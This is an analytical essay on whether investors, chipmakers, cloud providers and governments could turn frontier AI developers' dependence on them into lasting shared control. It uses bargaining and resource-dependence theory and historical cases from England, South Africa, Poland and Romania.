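# Whether frontier AI firms' dependence on investors, chipmakers, cloud providers and states could be used to win shared control

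## What frontier AI firms need from others, and the argument that this gives outsiders power

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, also train large models. None of these firms makes everything it needs. A model requires compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Compute in turn requires electricity, land, government permission and a lot of money. Much of this comes from investors, chipmakers, cloud companies that rent out computing, utilities and states.

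Like frontier AI firms today, some kings and autocrats needed money or cooperation that others could refuse. They gave up part of their power to get it. If the comparison holds, which is far from certain, those who supply AI firms could demand a share of control over AI as well as payment.

### From the lithography machine to the model

Nvidia is the main company that designs AI chips and sells them on the open market. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's attempt to measure every layer of the supply chain on one scale, puts the leading firm's share of AI chips at about 86 percent. Nvidia owns no chip factories. Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors, most of it at one company, TSMC. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines made only by the Dutch firm ASML. Three companies, SK Hynix,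 Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a working unit. The finished chips go into data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google take 63 percent of the revenue from renting out cloud infrastructure.

Akimitsu measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Lithography scores about 10,000, packaging 8,100, memory 4,174, cloud 1,410 and the use of the models about 1,150. Markets further up the supply chain from the developer are therefore more concentrated.

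This makes it harder to turn dependence into influence, because most of the companies without competitors have no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI, and those that deal with the two developers directly do have competitors. ASML could halt the whole industry, but to put a condition on one developer it would have to work through TSMC, then a chip designer, then a cloud company. The cloud figure needs some care because it measures revenue from cloud services of every kind. Akimitsu calls it a stand-in for installed computing capacity, which might be scarcer or in fewer hands. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites a similar warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that overall market shares can understate dependence on particular inputs that are hard to replace.

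Electricity does not fit the index because the problem is delay rather than a dominant seller. According to Akimitsu, a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years to connect to the grid. Local authorities must also approve data centre sites, and opposition to data centres has grown. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguished capacity that a developer has under contract from capacity that has power and permits.

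Frontier AI firms also need capital. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal roughly thirteen years of sales at the current rate. OpenAI had an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), and somebody outside the company has to cover losses of that size.

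### Firms that buy and firms that own

Anthropic and OpenAI are independent developers in the sense that they buy or rent most of the AI supply chain from other companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment. By the end of June, it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026) compares the two figures in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Other companies carry the buildings and chips on their balance sheets.

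Google DeepMind's parent owns data centres, runs one of the three big clouds and earns its money from advertising. Google also designs its own AI chips with help from the chip company Broadcom (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). Meta also builds data centres and pays for them largely out of advertising revenue. SpaceX owns enough Nvidia chips that it rents capacity to Anthropic. These integrated developers have fewer outsiders to satisfy. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points to a further advantage for companies that already control software, customers and distribution.

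Even integrated firms depend on others. Google's chips are made in Asian factories that use ASML's machines, and its data centres need power and permits. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* concludes that "no actor is fully autonomous", including the suppliers, since the factories depend on foreign equipment and the equipment makers depend on foreign parts. Firms that own hardware also still need investors. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, a record until Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

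Investors and cloud companies have a hold mainly on the independent developers, whereas every developer depends on chip factories, electricity and governments. A campaign that worked only through money and cloud contracts could therefore constrain Anthropic and OpenAI but leave Google free. It could also give Google more power. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, shareholders, customers and competitors all at once, and that they might put their own computing needs first. If Google used its position as a supplier to win a say over Anthropic, one frontier developer would gain power over another, which few people who want control of AI more widely shared would count as progress.

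### What would count as shared control

A pact is a negotiated agreement in which power holders accept limits on their rule in return for guarantees. The ruler might keep his throne, his property or his freedom from prosecution, while the other side gains a say. A pact differs from a conquest or a gift because either side could have refused it.

A pact over AI would have to deliver shared control, which means lasting rights for outsiders to make or veto decisions about how powerful AI is built and used, or to appoint the people who make them. For example, if a developer wants to train or release a model and an outsider objects, the outsider has shared control if it has the right to stop or change the decision and will still have that right in several years.

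Counterparties win many concessions that fail this test. The simplest is money, such as interest, rent or a share of profits. Commercial terms can be worth more. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a comparison of the big AI partnerships by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, reports that Microsoft may use OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, build OpenAI's models into its own products and resell OpenAI's services. None of these rights lets Microsoft decide what OpenAI makes. Counterparties also gain information. A cloud company learns a good deal about a developer from its computing needs, and an investor may receive accounts or safety reports, but neither can block a decision just by knowing about it. Advisory seats come closest to passing the test, because an observer can attend board meetings and argue, but the board may ignore the advice.

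Anthropic's Class N shares carry a claim on profits but generally no vote, and their holders are "primarily strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its Class T shares carry no claim on profits, but they let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elect a majority of the board. That power has the form of shared control, but Anthropic set up the trust itself; no supplier obtained it in exchange for chips or capital. The trust shows that a developer can separate votes from money, but not that dependence forces a developer to do so.

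Shared control is also a lower bar than democratic control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to AI the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries and irrigation systems. One of her principles is that most people affected by a set of rules can take part in changing them. A sovereign wealth fund with a veto over new models would meet the definition of shared control but fall far short of this principle.

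### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument is this:

1. Rulers short of resources have traded power for them.
2. Frontier developers are short of resources that others control.
3. Those others can credibly withhold them.
4. They would ask for shared control and not just for profit.
5. What they win would last after the need has passed.

Therefore, outsiders could use the developers' dependence to win lasting shared control over AI.

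Premise 1 is meant to show that such trades happen. If it is false, the other premises might still be true of AI firms, but there would be no precedent to support them. Premises 2 to 5 form a chain, and they can be quite implausible together even if each is plausible. Someone who gives each of the four a 70 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones in the chain are true should give all four together about a 24 percent chance.

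The argument also requires the same actors to be able to withhold what AI firms need, to want shared control and to make it last. It fails if chip factories can withhold supplies, governments want control and only charities would make it last. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an essay on the pace of AI development, describes a system with no single centre, in which AI firms, governments, investors and the companies that deploy AI each hold "a lever the others do not". This is encouraging if they act together, but otherwise it may mean that none of them has enough power to win shared control.

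Evidence for premise 1 would be cases in which lenders or taxpayers gained a say because a ruler needed their money, while similar rulers with money of their own conceded less. Cases in which rulers gave up power because of war or revolt instead would count against it. So would a relevant difference between kings and companies. An obvious candidate is that a king could often default on his debts with impunity, which gave his lenders reason to want power over him, whereas a lender to Anthropic can go to court.

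Much of the evidence already described favours premise 2. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Easy substitution would count against the premise, and there is some of that too. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips and has begun to lease dedicated data centres to rely less on its competitors' clouds. Capital raises a subtler difficulty, because a developer that sells shares to the public depends heavily on investors as a group but hardly at all on any one of them, and a crowd of small shareholders cannot easily negotiate.

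Dependence turns into leverage, the ability to win a concession by threatening to withhold something, only if the threat is believable. Here Akimitsu has a useful piece of arithmetic. The effect of an input's price on the cost of a product is proportional to the input's share of that cost:

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

where *C* is the cost of making one unit, *p* the price of input *i*, and θ the fraction of the cost that goes on that input. If a metal makes up 1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 1 percent to the cost. Refusing to sell the metal can stop production altogether. The threat to fear from the supplier of a cheap, irreplaceable input is therefore refusal, and states have carried it out. China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's raw gallium, put the metal under export licences in 2023 and banned its sale to the United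 States in 2024. American controls on advanced chips also make access conditional, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes; one rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, would have capped computing power by company and by country.

Private suppliers have a weaker record because cutting off a customer would hurt them too. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes its cloud providers much of the promised money whether or not it uses the capacity. A provider that cut Anthropic off would put that income at risk, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also reduce the value of their own shares in the company. The strongest support for Premise 3 would be a case in which a supplier stopped deliveries, bore the loss and got what it asked for.

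Premise 4 seems to be the weakest so far. The publicly known terms are mostly commercial. For instance, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI companies and international law, describes an inverse relationship between leverage and interest in restraining the companies, in which users have only the interest and the companies have only the leverage. This does not settle the question for chipmakers, pension funds or governments, whose interests differ from those of both groups. A contract in which one of them accepted a lower return in exchange for a veto over training or release would be strong evidence for the premise, while a long run of deals in which none of them asked for such a veto would be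 strong evidence against it.

Whether premise 5 holds depends on timing. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats today's concentrated chip supply as an asset that governments must work to preserve, which implies that they could lose it. Similarly, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that the stronger party gains bargaining power as it becomes less dependent on the weaker one, so the weaker party gets worse terms if commitments are made late. That model is about humans and AI systems, and its result may not hold for companies and their suppliers.

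One real case, however, points in the same direction. OpenAI was a research lab that needed money and computing power when it made its first deal with Microsoft in 2019. As OpenAI's value grew, the two renegotiated, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner reports that OpenAI ended Microsoft's access to some categories of research and won more freedom to use other cloud providers. Microsoft kept much, including its equity and its access to the models. But these were commercial rights that both sides could renegotiate. For premise 5 to hold, outsiders would need rights that a developer could not bargain back once it had grown rich, such as a charter veto that only the holder can give up.

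## When dependence gives the other side leverage

As OpenAI came to need Microsoft less, it won back some of what it had conceded. Sociologists and economists have both tried to explain how dependence leads to concessions. Their theories overlap a good deal and also explain how a firm can depend heavily on a supplier that has almost no leverage over it.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of ranking people or groups as powerful in general. To say that someone has power means little, he argued, until one adds over whom. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

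$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide and the harder it is to get elsewhere, taking into account what B would give up by switching. One of Emerson's examples is a home builder who needs a loan. The lender has more power the more the builder wants the house and the fewer other lenders are willing to fund it.

Power in this sense is a potential, visible only when A demands something that B would rather refuse. For Emerson, the demand can be about anything. For example, someone who depends on another person's love and respect might commit a crime to keep it. By the same reasoning, a developer that needs chips might accept limits on which models it releases, even though release has nothing to do with chips. The argument for shared control needs this step, but Emerson made it part of his definition, which doesn't show that chipmakers or banks bargain that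 way.

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) applied the idea to companies, hospitals and other organisations, and called it resource dependence. TheorizeIt's reference page *Resource dependency theory* lists the three conditions that give one organisation power over another: the importance of the resource, discretion over its use, and a lack of alternatives.

Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource is important if the organisation could not keep functioning without it. Even a cheap input can therefore be important, as gallium is to chipmakers. Discretion is the ability to decide who gets the resource, and the resource's owner doesn't always have it. A government that licenses exports has discretion over chips it has never owned. A cloud provider that has promised its chips to a developer for ten years has given up much of its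 discretion, though it still owns them.

Dependence also provokes efforts to escape it. Emerson listed four ways to even out a lopsided relationship: the weaker party can want the thing less, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the stronger party, or join forces with others in its position. Anthropic's use of four families of chips is an example of the second. Finding other sources is easiest for firms that are already strong. The textbook chapter *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations* describes research from 1990 in which powerful companies reduced their ties to their main investment bank and built relationships with others, while weaker companies had to stay with theirs. Developers also have a reason to resist small demands. Nienhüser notes that outsiders judge their chances by past success, so an organisation that gives in once can expect more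 demands.

Researchers have tested Pfeffer and Salancik's theory less than its fame suggests. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) reviews 1,772 articles in 29 leading journals, all of which cite Pfeffer and Salancik's book. Of these, 1,442 made no attempt to engage with the theory, and only 88 tested it. The tests generally supported the theory, but results on boards of directors were mixed.

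That exception matters here because a board seat is the nearest thing in this literature to shared control. Pfeffer and Salancik expected organisations to offer seats to those they depended on, giving up some sovereignty in return for support, but few large companies do. According to the same textbook chapter, a 1994 sample of 786 large American firms found that no more than 4 percent of the manufacturers had an executive from a major buyer or supplier industry on the board, and about one in twelve had an executive from one of the hundred largest banks. A supplier on the board would put the company at a severe disadvantage in price negotiations with that supplier. The count would not include vetoes written into contracts, and a start-up short of cash may behave differently from an established manufacturer, but large manufacturers routinely depend on suppliers and very rarely give them seats.

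### Unequal dependence and mutual dependence

General Motors once relied on Fisher Body for car bodies that it could not easily get in volume elsewhere. Fisher relied on General Motors too, because it had no other customer of that size. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, use this example to illustrate that two organisations can each have power over the other.

Suppose each side's dependence on the other has a score out of ten. A pair that scores 9 and 2 has a large imbalance. Pairs that score 9 and 9 or 2 and 2 have none, but a quarrel would do far more harm to the first pair than to the second, which would barely be affected. Emerson called the difference between the two scores the power advantage and their average the cohesion of the relationship. Pfeffer and Salancik combined the two measures under the term "interdependence".

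Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, again separated power imbalance from mutual dependence. They studied mergers and acquisitions between industries among American public companies from 1985 to 2000. A merger is the most complete way to deal with a troublesome supplier, because the buyer no longer has to bargain with it. The two researchers found that mutual dependence drove mergers while imbalance obstructed them, so not every kind of dependence pushed firms to merge. Davis and Cobb explain that the stronger firm does not want to merge with its dependents because it would lose the benefits of being stronger.

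So the party with the most to gain from ending a lopsided relationship is the least able to end it. This is modestly good news for anyone who hopes that developers will stay dependent on the most powerful chip firms. It is much less informative about shared control, because a merger puts both firms under one owner and gives outsiders no say. The more useful lesson is that even when a developer needs a lot from a cloud provider, we can infer little about leverage until we also know what the provider needs from the developer.

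Even a real advantage may not be worth using. Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied two American carmakers' relationships with their suppliers. The carmakers did better when they and their suppliers depended heavily on each other, partly because they worked together more and exchanged better information. They did worse when they had the advantage. Piskorski and Casciaro found something similar in the profit rates of American industries from 1977 to 1992. When two sides need each other a lot and unequal terms seem unfair, trade can fall so much that the stronger side ends up with a larger share of a much smaller total.

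These findings suggest that a cloud provider has commercial reasons not to press a developer hard. A government that cared about safety or security and had no profits at stake in the relationship would have fewer such reasons.

### From fallback to price

Economists put numbers on the same idea. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the problem of how two parties would divide the gains from a deal. In its simplest form, each side receives its fallback, meaning what it would get without an agreement, plus half of whatever the agreement adds:

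$$x_S = f_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(V - f_S - f_D)$$

Here *V* is the value of the deal, *f_S* and *f_D* are the supplier's and the developer's fallbacks, and *x* is what the supplier receives. The developer gets the rest.

Suppose a deal is worth 100, the supplier could get 10 without it, and the two sides split equally whatever the deal adds. If the developer could get 70 without the deal, the two sides would have 80 between them anyway, so the deal adds 20. The supplier gets its 10 plus half of 20, which is 20. If the developer could get only 20 without the deal, the deal adds 70, and the supplier gets 10 plus 35, which is 45. The supplier gets 25 more only because the developer's alternative is worse, without having improved its product or found another customer.

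| Developer's fallback | Supplier's fallback | Gain from agreeing | Supplier gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 | 10 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 70 | 40 | None | 40 (no deal) | 70 (no deal) |

If the supplier finds other buyers, so that its own fallback rises from 10 to 40 while the developer's stays at 20, its take rises from 45 to 60. The supplier gains half a point for each point added to its own fallback, just as it does for each point taken off the developer's. A chipmaker with other customers waiting can therefore gain leverage even if the developer's needs don't change.

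The last row of the table shows a limit. If the developer can get 70 on its own and the supplier can get 40, they are better off apart. The supplier then gets its 40 but has no influence on the developer.

The equal split of the gain is an assumption. Miklánek's lecture slides, *Game Theory 9*, give risk aversion and differences in bargaining power as reasons for an unequal split. If the developer could keep three quarters of the gain in the second row, the supplier would get 27.5 instead of 45. A young company that might not survive a failed negotiation is likely to be the more cautious side, which would shift the split in the supplier's favor.

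The formula also doesn't determine whether the supplier takes its share in money or in rights. Suppose a veto over new models would cost the developer 30 and be worth 5 to the supplier. Both would then prefer a cash payment of 15 to the veto. Leverage determines how much the supplier can get, but the supplier will use it to win a veto only if the veto is worth more to the supplier than it costs the developer.

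### When an alternative matters

A party's "fallback" could mean either what it receives while the dispute continues or what it would receive if it left for good.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses two models in which the sides take turns making offers. They settle to avoid delay in the first model and to avoid the risk that talks break down in the second. As these pressures become very small, both models lead to Nash's solution, provided the right fallback is used. The fallback is what each side gets during the dispute in the first model and what each side gets after a breakdown in the second.

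An outside option, the best that a party could get by leaving, works differently. It sets the least that the party will accept, so it changes the split only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying. Suppose neither side earns anything during a dispute, so that they would split the 100 equally. If the developer could make only 20 with a second supplier, its threat to leave is not credible, because it would be giving up 50, and the split stays equal. If it could make 70 with the second supplier, the threat is credible, and the first supplier has to offer 70, leaving it with 30.

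*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested the prediction that outside options are irrelevant unless someone would take them. The prediction did well in comparison with the common practice of putting outside options straight into Nash's formula, under which even the poor alternative would have helped the developer.

The distinction could matter a lot for a frontier developer. A second-rate cloud provider that the developer could move to in two years helps it little in today's negotiation. If that provider already runs some of the developer's models, however, it keeps revenue coming in during a standoff, which improves the developer's fallback when delay is costly. A developer with excellent long-run alternatives could still bargain from a weak position if its customers would leave after a week without service.

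### Hold-up and long contracts

A party can lose its bargaining power as soon as it makes an investment it cannot recover elsewhere. The other side can then demand better terms, a practice called hold-up. The economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave a well-known account of it in 1978, and Oliver Williamson made it central to his explanation of why firms buy some things and make others themselves.

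A data centre might cost 70 to build and be worth 100 to the developer it was designed for, but only 20 to anybody else. Building it would create a net gain of 30, so it is worth building. But if the cloud provider builds it before negotiating, the 70 has already been spent when bargaining starts. Without an agreement, the provider would have 20 and the developer nothing, so an agreement adds 80. Nash's formula splits this gain equally, which gives the provider 20 plus 40, or 60. That is 10 less than it spent, so a provider that foresees this outcome will not build.

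A contract signed before construction solves the problem. If the developer commits to pay a total of 85, it and the provider each make 15. A take-or-pay commitment, which obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, stops the developer from asking for a discount later. The developer needs protection too, because once it has written its software for one company's chips and promised service to its own customers, the provider could threaten to cut it off unless it pays more. Fixed prices and guaranteed delivery dates protect the developer from that threat.

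Firms can also merge to avoid the problem. In *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, Bena, Erel and colleagues compared the patents that inventors at acquired companies filed before and after a merger. After the merger, their patents became 28.9 to 46.8 percent more specific to the work of the acquirer's inventors. This fits the theory that firms hold back from specialised investment until they have protection, but also the simpler explanation that the new owner tells the inventors what to work on.

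Long contracts therefore temporarily suspend leverage. A provider that withholds promised capacity to win a veto over training is in breach, and the developer can sue. Anyone who wants shared control has a better chance if they ask before signing, at renewal, or when the developer needs more than the contract provides. Bargaining power also shifts as investments pay off, which is another reason to ask early.

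### Four tests

The theories suggest four questions to put to any claim that a counterparty has leverage over a frontier developer.

1. Is the input essential? If the developer could carry on almost as well without it, its fallback is close to the full value of the deal and there is little to bargain over.
2. Is it hard to replace? A substitute has to be good enough and has to arrive in time. Chips that another company could deliver in three years do not help a developer that needs them this spring.
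3. Can the holder afford to withhold it? The holder needs a legal right to refuse and the means to survive refusing.
4. Can rival holders act together? If they cannot, the developer can turn to whichever of them asks for least.

The third question is easy to underrate. Suppose the developer again has a fallback of 20, but losing its business would leave the provider with an idle data centre and debts, a fallback of minus 40. The agreement now adds 120, and the provider gets minus 40 plus 60, which is 20. It would get the same if its own fallback were 10 and the developer's were 70, so a supplier's desperation can reduce what it gets as much as a customer's self-sufficiency can.

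Competition between suppliers can reduce their leverage even further. A single supplier got 45 when the developer had a fallback of 20. Suppose a second supplier offers an identical product, and each supplier could earn 10 by selling elsewhere. The developer needs the product as much as before, but it can now buy from either supplier. If the first asks for 45, the second will offer 44, and the bidding continues until the price is barely above 10. The developer keeps about 90.

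The two suppliers now earn a total of 20. If they bargained as one, the supplier that made the sale would get 45 and the other would earn 10 elsewhere, for a total of 55, or 27.5 each if they split it equally. Both would be better off, but their agreement would be fragile because either could break it by offering the developer a price of 44 and keeping all the money.

The same logic applies to a demand for control. If one cloud provider insists on a veto over new models and its competitor does not, the developer signs with the competitor, so the first provider loses the business and neither provider gets a veto.

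This example assumes that each supplier can meet the developer's whole need. If each had only half the chips the developer wanted, the developer would have to buy from both, and neither could take the sale from the other by cutting its price. A developer like Anthropic, which describes itself as short of compute, may be closer to this position. A measure of competition should therefore count only suppliers with capacity to spare.

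Emerson illustrated the problem with children. A and B are each other's only playmates and take turns. Then C moves in and befriends A, and A slowly comes to dominate B. If B and C also become friends, each has another playmate and A loses the advantage. Emerson did not count this as a coalition, because B and C still deal with A separately and a coalition must deal with A as a single party. Cloud providers may likewise know each other well, and even trade with each other, without dealing with AI firms as a single party.

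Firms can become a single party by merging. *Horizontal acquisitions and buying power* (2011) reports that when competing buyers merge, they push down the prices of suppliers that depend on them. But *Resource Dependence Dynamics*, a study of advertising agencies, predicted that clients shared by two merging agencies would pull away, depending on their alternatives, and found that such mergers do provoke a reaction. Suppliers that combined to demand a say over AI would similarly give developers a reason to look for other suppliers.

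Companies could instead stay separate and agree to make the same demand, but competition law hinders this. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 exists largely to stop rival firms from acting as a cartel. A government can align rivals more easily, because it can attach one condition to every chipmaker's export licence and so make them impose the same terms without any agreement between them.

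## Rulers who gave up power when they needed money

Premise 1 of the argument is that rulers short of resources have given up power to get them. Many rulers have run out of money and many have given up power, but it is harder to show that the lack of money was the reason they gave it up.

### What the sides exchange

The best-known theory of pacts comes from O'Donnell and Schmitter's *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), a study of the end of dictatorships in Latin America and southern Europe. In their theory, the core of a pact is an agreement among a select group of people not to harm one another's vital interests. In a typical early pact, the officers who run a dictatorship restore basic rights and allow some public criticism. Their moderate opponents agree to avoid violence, to wait before pressing their claim to govern and to leave past abuses unpunished.

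Such a bargain requires two sides that need each other and cannot impose their will on each other. Nobody has to offer guarantees to rulers in complete disarray, and rulers who are strong enough can dictate the terms of their own departure. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought pacts improved the odds of a lasting democracy, though they admitted that the negotiators were few, did not always publish the terms and tried to keep outsiders from competing with them. An agreement on AI between a developer, a bank and a ministry could easily have the same faults.

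Money matters little in this theory, because each side mainly offers restraint in return for the other's. Haggard and Kaufman (1995) gave money a larger role in *The Political Economy of Democratic Transitions*. They compared twelve countries in Latin America and Asia and argued that rulers who left office during an economic crisis had less control over the terms of their exit than those who left in good times. Wright (2010) summarises the reasoning in *Exit During Crisis*. A dictator keeps allies loyal with profits, public jobs and subsidies. In a crisis he can afford fewer of them, so business owners desert him, workers protest and members of the regime disagree about what to do.

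Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency in 1990, when the economy was growing, and stayed on as head of the army for eight more years. Argentina's generals, by contrast, left power in 1983 during a debt crisis, and within two years several were on trial. But the generals had also just lost the Falklands War, so it is difficult to know how much of their weakness came from debt.

A crisis also weakens a ruler against everyone at once. The argument about AI depends on more specific cases, in which a lender or supplier withholds what the ruler needs until it gets a say in decisions.

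### England after 1688

England comes closest. In the early seventeenth century, the Stuart kings regularly spent more than they received. In 1617, the Crown received £450,000 and spent £486,000 (North and Weingast 1989, *Constitutions and Commitment*). It covered such gaps by selling land, which reduced its later income. Parliament could grant new taxes, but it wanted limits on royal power in exchange, and the kings refused.

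For most of the century, this refusal to grant money made the Crown more predatory. It sold monopolies and titles, and it demanded loans under threat. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent, but the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. Civil war broke out in 1642, and Parliament's side executed Charles I and abolished the monarchy. The restored monarchy was not much more reliable. In 1672 it suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

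The settlement came after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. James II had turned even his own supporters against him, and the Dutch prince William of Orange invaded at the invitation of James's opponents. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary. It took exclusive authority over new taxes and the right to veto and audit spending. The Crown lost the special courts that had enforced its decrees, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. In return, Parliament agreed to supply enough tax revenue to put the government on a sound financial footing, which allowed William to fight a major war against France.

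North and Weingast use the government's borrowing to measure how much more lenders trusted it:

| Period | Annual spending | Debt | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.0 million | 6 to 30 percent, short-term loans only |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million | 6.3 percent |
| 1720–21 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million | 5 percent |
| 1739–40 | £6.2 million | £47.4 million | 3 percent |

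The rates from 1697 onwards are for individual long-term loans. The first such loan, in 1693, carried 14 percent interest. A borrower who wants much more money would normally have to pay a higher rate, but the government paid a lower one. North and Weingast infer that lenders thought it much more likely to keep its promises.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, dispute this. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Glorious Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. The rates also moved together with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Other critics say the most important reforms came gradually, before 1688. Cox (2012),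 in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, answers the critics by crediting a different set of reforms.

This dispute is mostly about whether the concession helped the Crown borrow. The Crown did accept lasting limits, so England supports premise 1 even if Sussman and Yafeh are right. The order of events is a bigger problem. An army removed James, not a need for money, and only then did Parliament settle terms with his successor. The successor needed money for a war, which helped Parliament set the terms, but Parliament also had a vacant throne to offer him.

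### South Africa and the foreign banks

In July 1985, South Africa's white-minority government declared a state of emergency in response to an uprising in the Black townships. Soon afterwards, the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other foreign banks followed. The country owed about $24 billion abroad, most of it due within a year, so it relied on lenders to keep renewing their loans. On 1 September the government stopped repaying the principal on about $14 billion of this debt but kept paying interest.

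The banks could refuse to renew their loans to South Africa because the loans were short-term. They could legally withdraw every few months, which a cloud provider with a ten-year contract cannot do. Chase attributed its decision to the risk of lending to a country in turmoil, although American campaigners had also been pressing banks to leave. The banks used their position to get their money back, and the agreements that followed set a repayment schedule without addressing the constitution.

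President P. W. Botha responded with a harsher state of emergency, under which the police detained thousands of people. The large concessions came in February 1990, four and a half years after the banks left. Botha's successor, F. W. de Klerk, legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released its leader, Nelson Mandela. By then the banks' immediate pressure had eased, because an October 1989 agreement had spread repayments out until 1993.

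The loss of credit probably still mattered. South Africa had to export more than it imported to repay its debts, which held back growth, and some white business leaders began to look for a way out of the crisis. A group flew to Zambia to meet the exiled ANC in September 1985, within weeks of the standstill. Haggard and Kaufman described this kind of desertion. But strikes and township protests continued through much of the decade, the United States imposed trade sanctions in 1986, and the end of the Cold War made the ANC look less dangerous to the government.

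The settlement fits O'Donnell and Schmitter's theory well. The ANC could make the country very hard to govern but could not defeat the army, while the government could not restore order for long without the ANC. The interim constitution of 1993 gave every adult the vote. It also guaranteed cabinet posts to parties with at least 5 percent of the seats, protected civil servants' pensions and promised an amnesty for political crimes.

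In South Africa, the foreign banks withheld the money, but the Black majority gained the vote. In England, Parliament had both withheld taxes and won control over them. A supplier's refusal to deal with an AI developer might work more as the banks' refusal did in South Africa. It could weaken the developer enough for a regulator or someone else to win concessions the supplier never asked for.

### Poland and Romania

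Poland's communist government borrowed heavily from the West in the 1970s and by 1981 could not keep up its payments. That December it imposed martial law and suspended Solidarity, an independent trade union with millions of members. Western governments broke off talks on rescheduling the debts Poland owed them, and the United States held up Poland's application to join the International Monetary Fund. They wanted Poland to end martial law, free political prisoners and resume talks with the Church and Solidarity.

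Of the four countries, Poland is the clearest case of creditors asking for something besides money, and they got part of what they asked for. Poland ended martial law in 1983 and released most of its remaining political prisoners in 1986. The United States lifted its last sanctions in 1987. Poland's concessions fell well short of shared control, because the government could have arrested the same people again.

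Power changed hands in Poland in 1989. The country's foreign debt had reached about $40 billion, and strikes in 1988 had convinced the communist government that it could not carry out painful economic reforms without Solidarity's cooperation. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had made it increasingly clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the government. At the Round Table talks from February to April, the government agreed to legalise Solidarity, create a freely elected Senate and open 35 percent of the seats in the lower house to free competition. The communists and their allies kept the other 65 percent and expected to hold the presidency.

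Poland's government was unable to pay its debts in both 1981 and 1989. It sent tanks into the streets in 1981 but negotiated with the opposition in 1989. Debt alone therefore can't explain the different responses, and the change in Moscow is at least as good an explanation.

Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator of Romania, tried to end his dependence on creditors by repaying the country's debt, which was roughly $10 billion at the start of the 1980s. He exported food and fuel while Romanians lived with rationing and unheated homes, and he finished repaying in the spring of 1989. That December, protests spread from the city of Timișoara to the capital, the army changed sides, and a firing squad executed him on Christmas Day. He had removed his creditors' leverage without making a pact with anyone, but he still needed soldiers to obey him.

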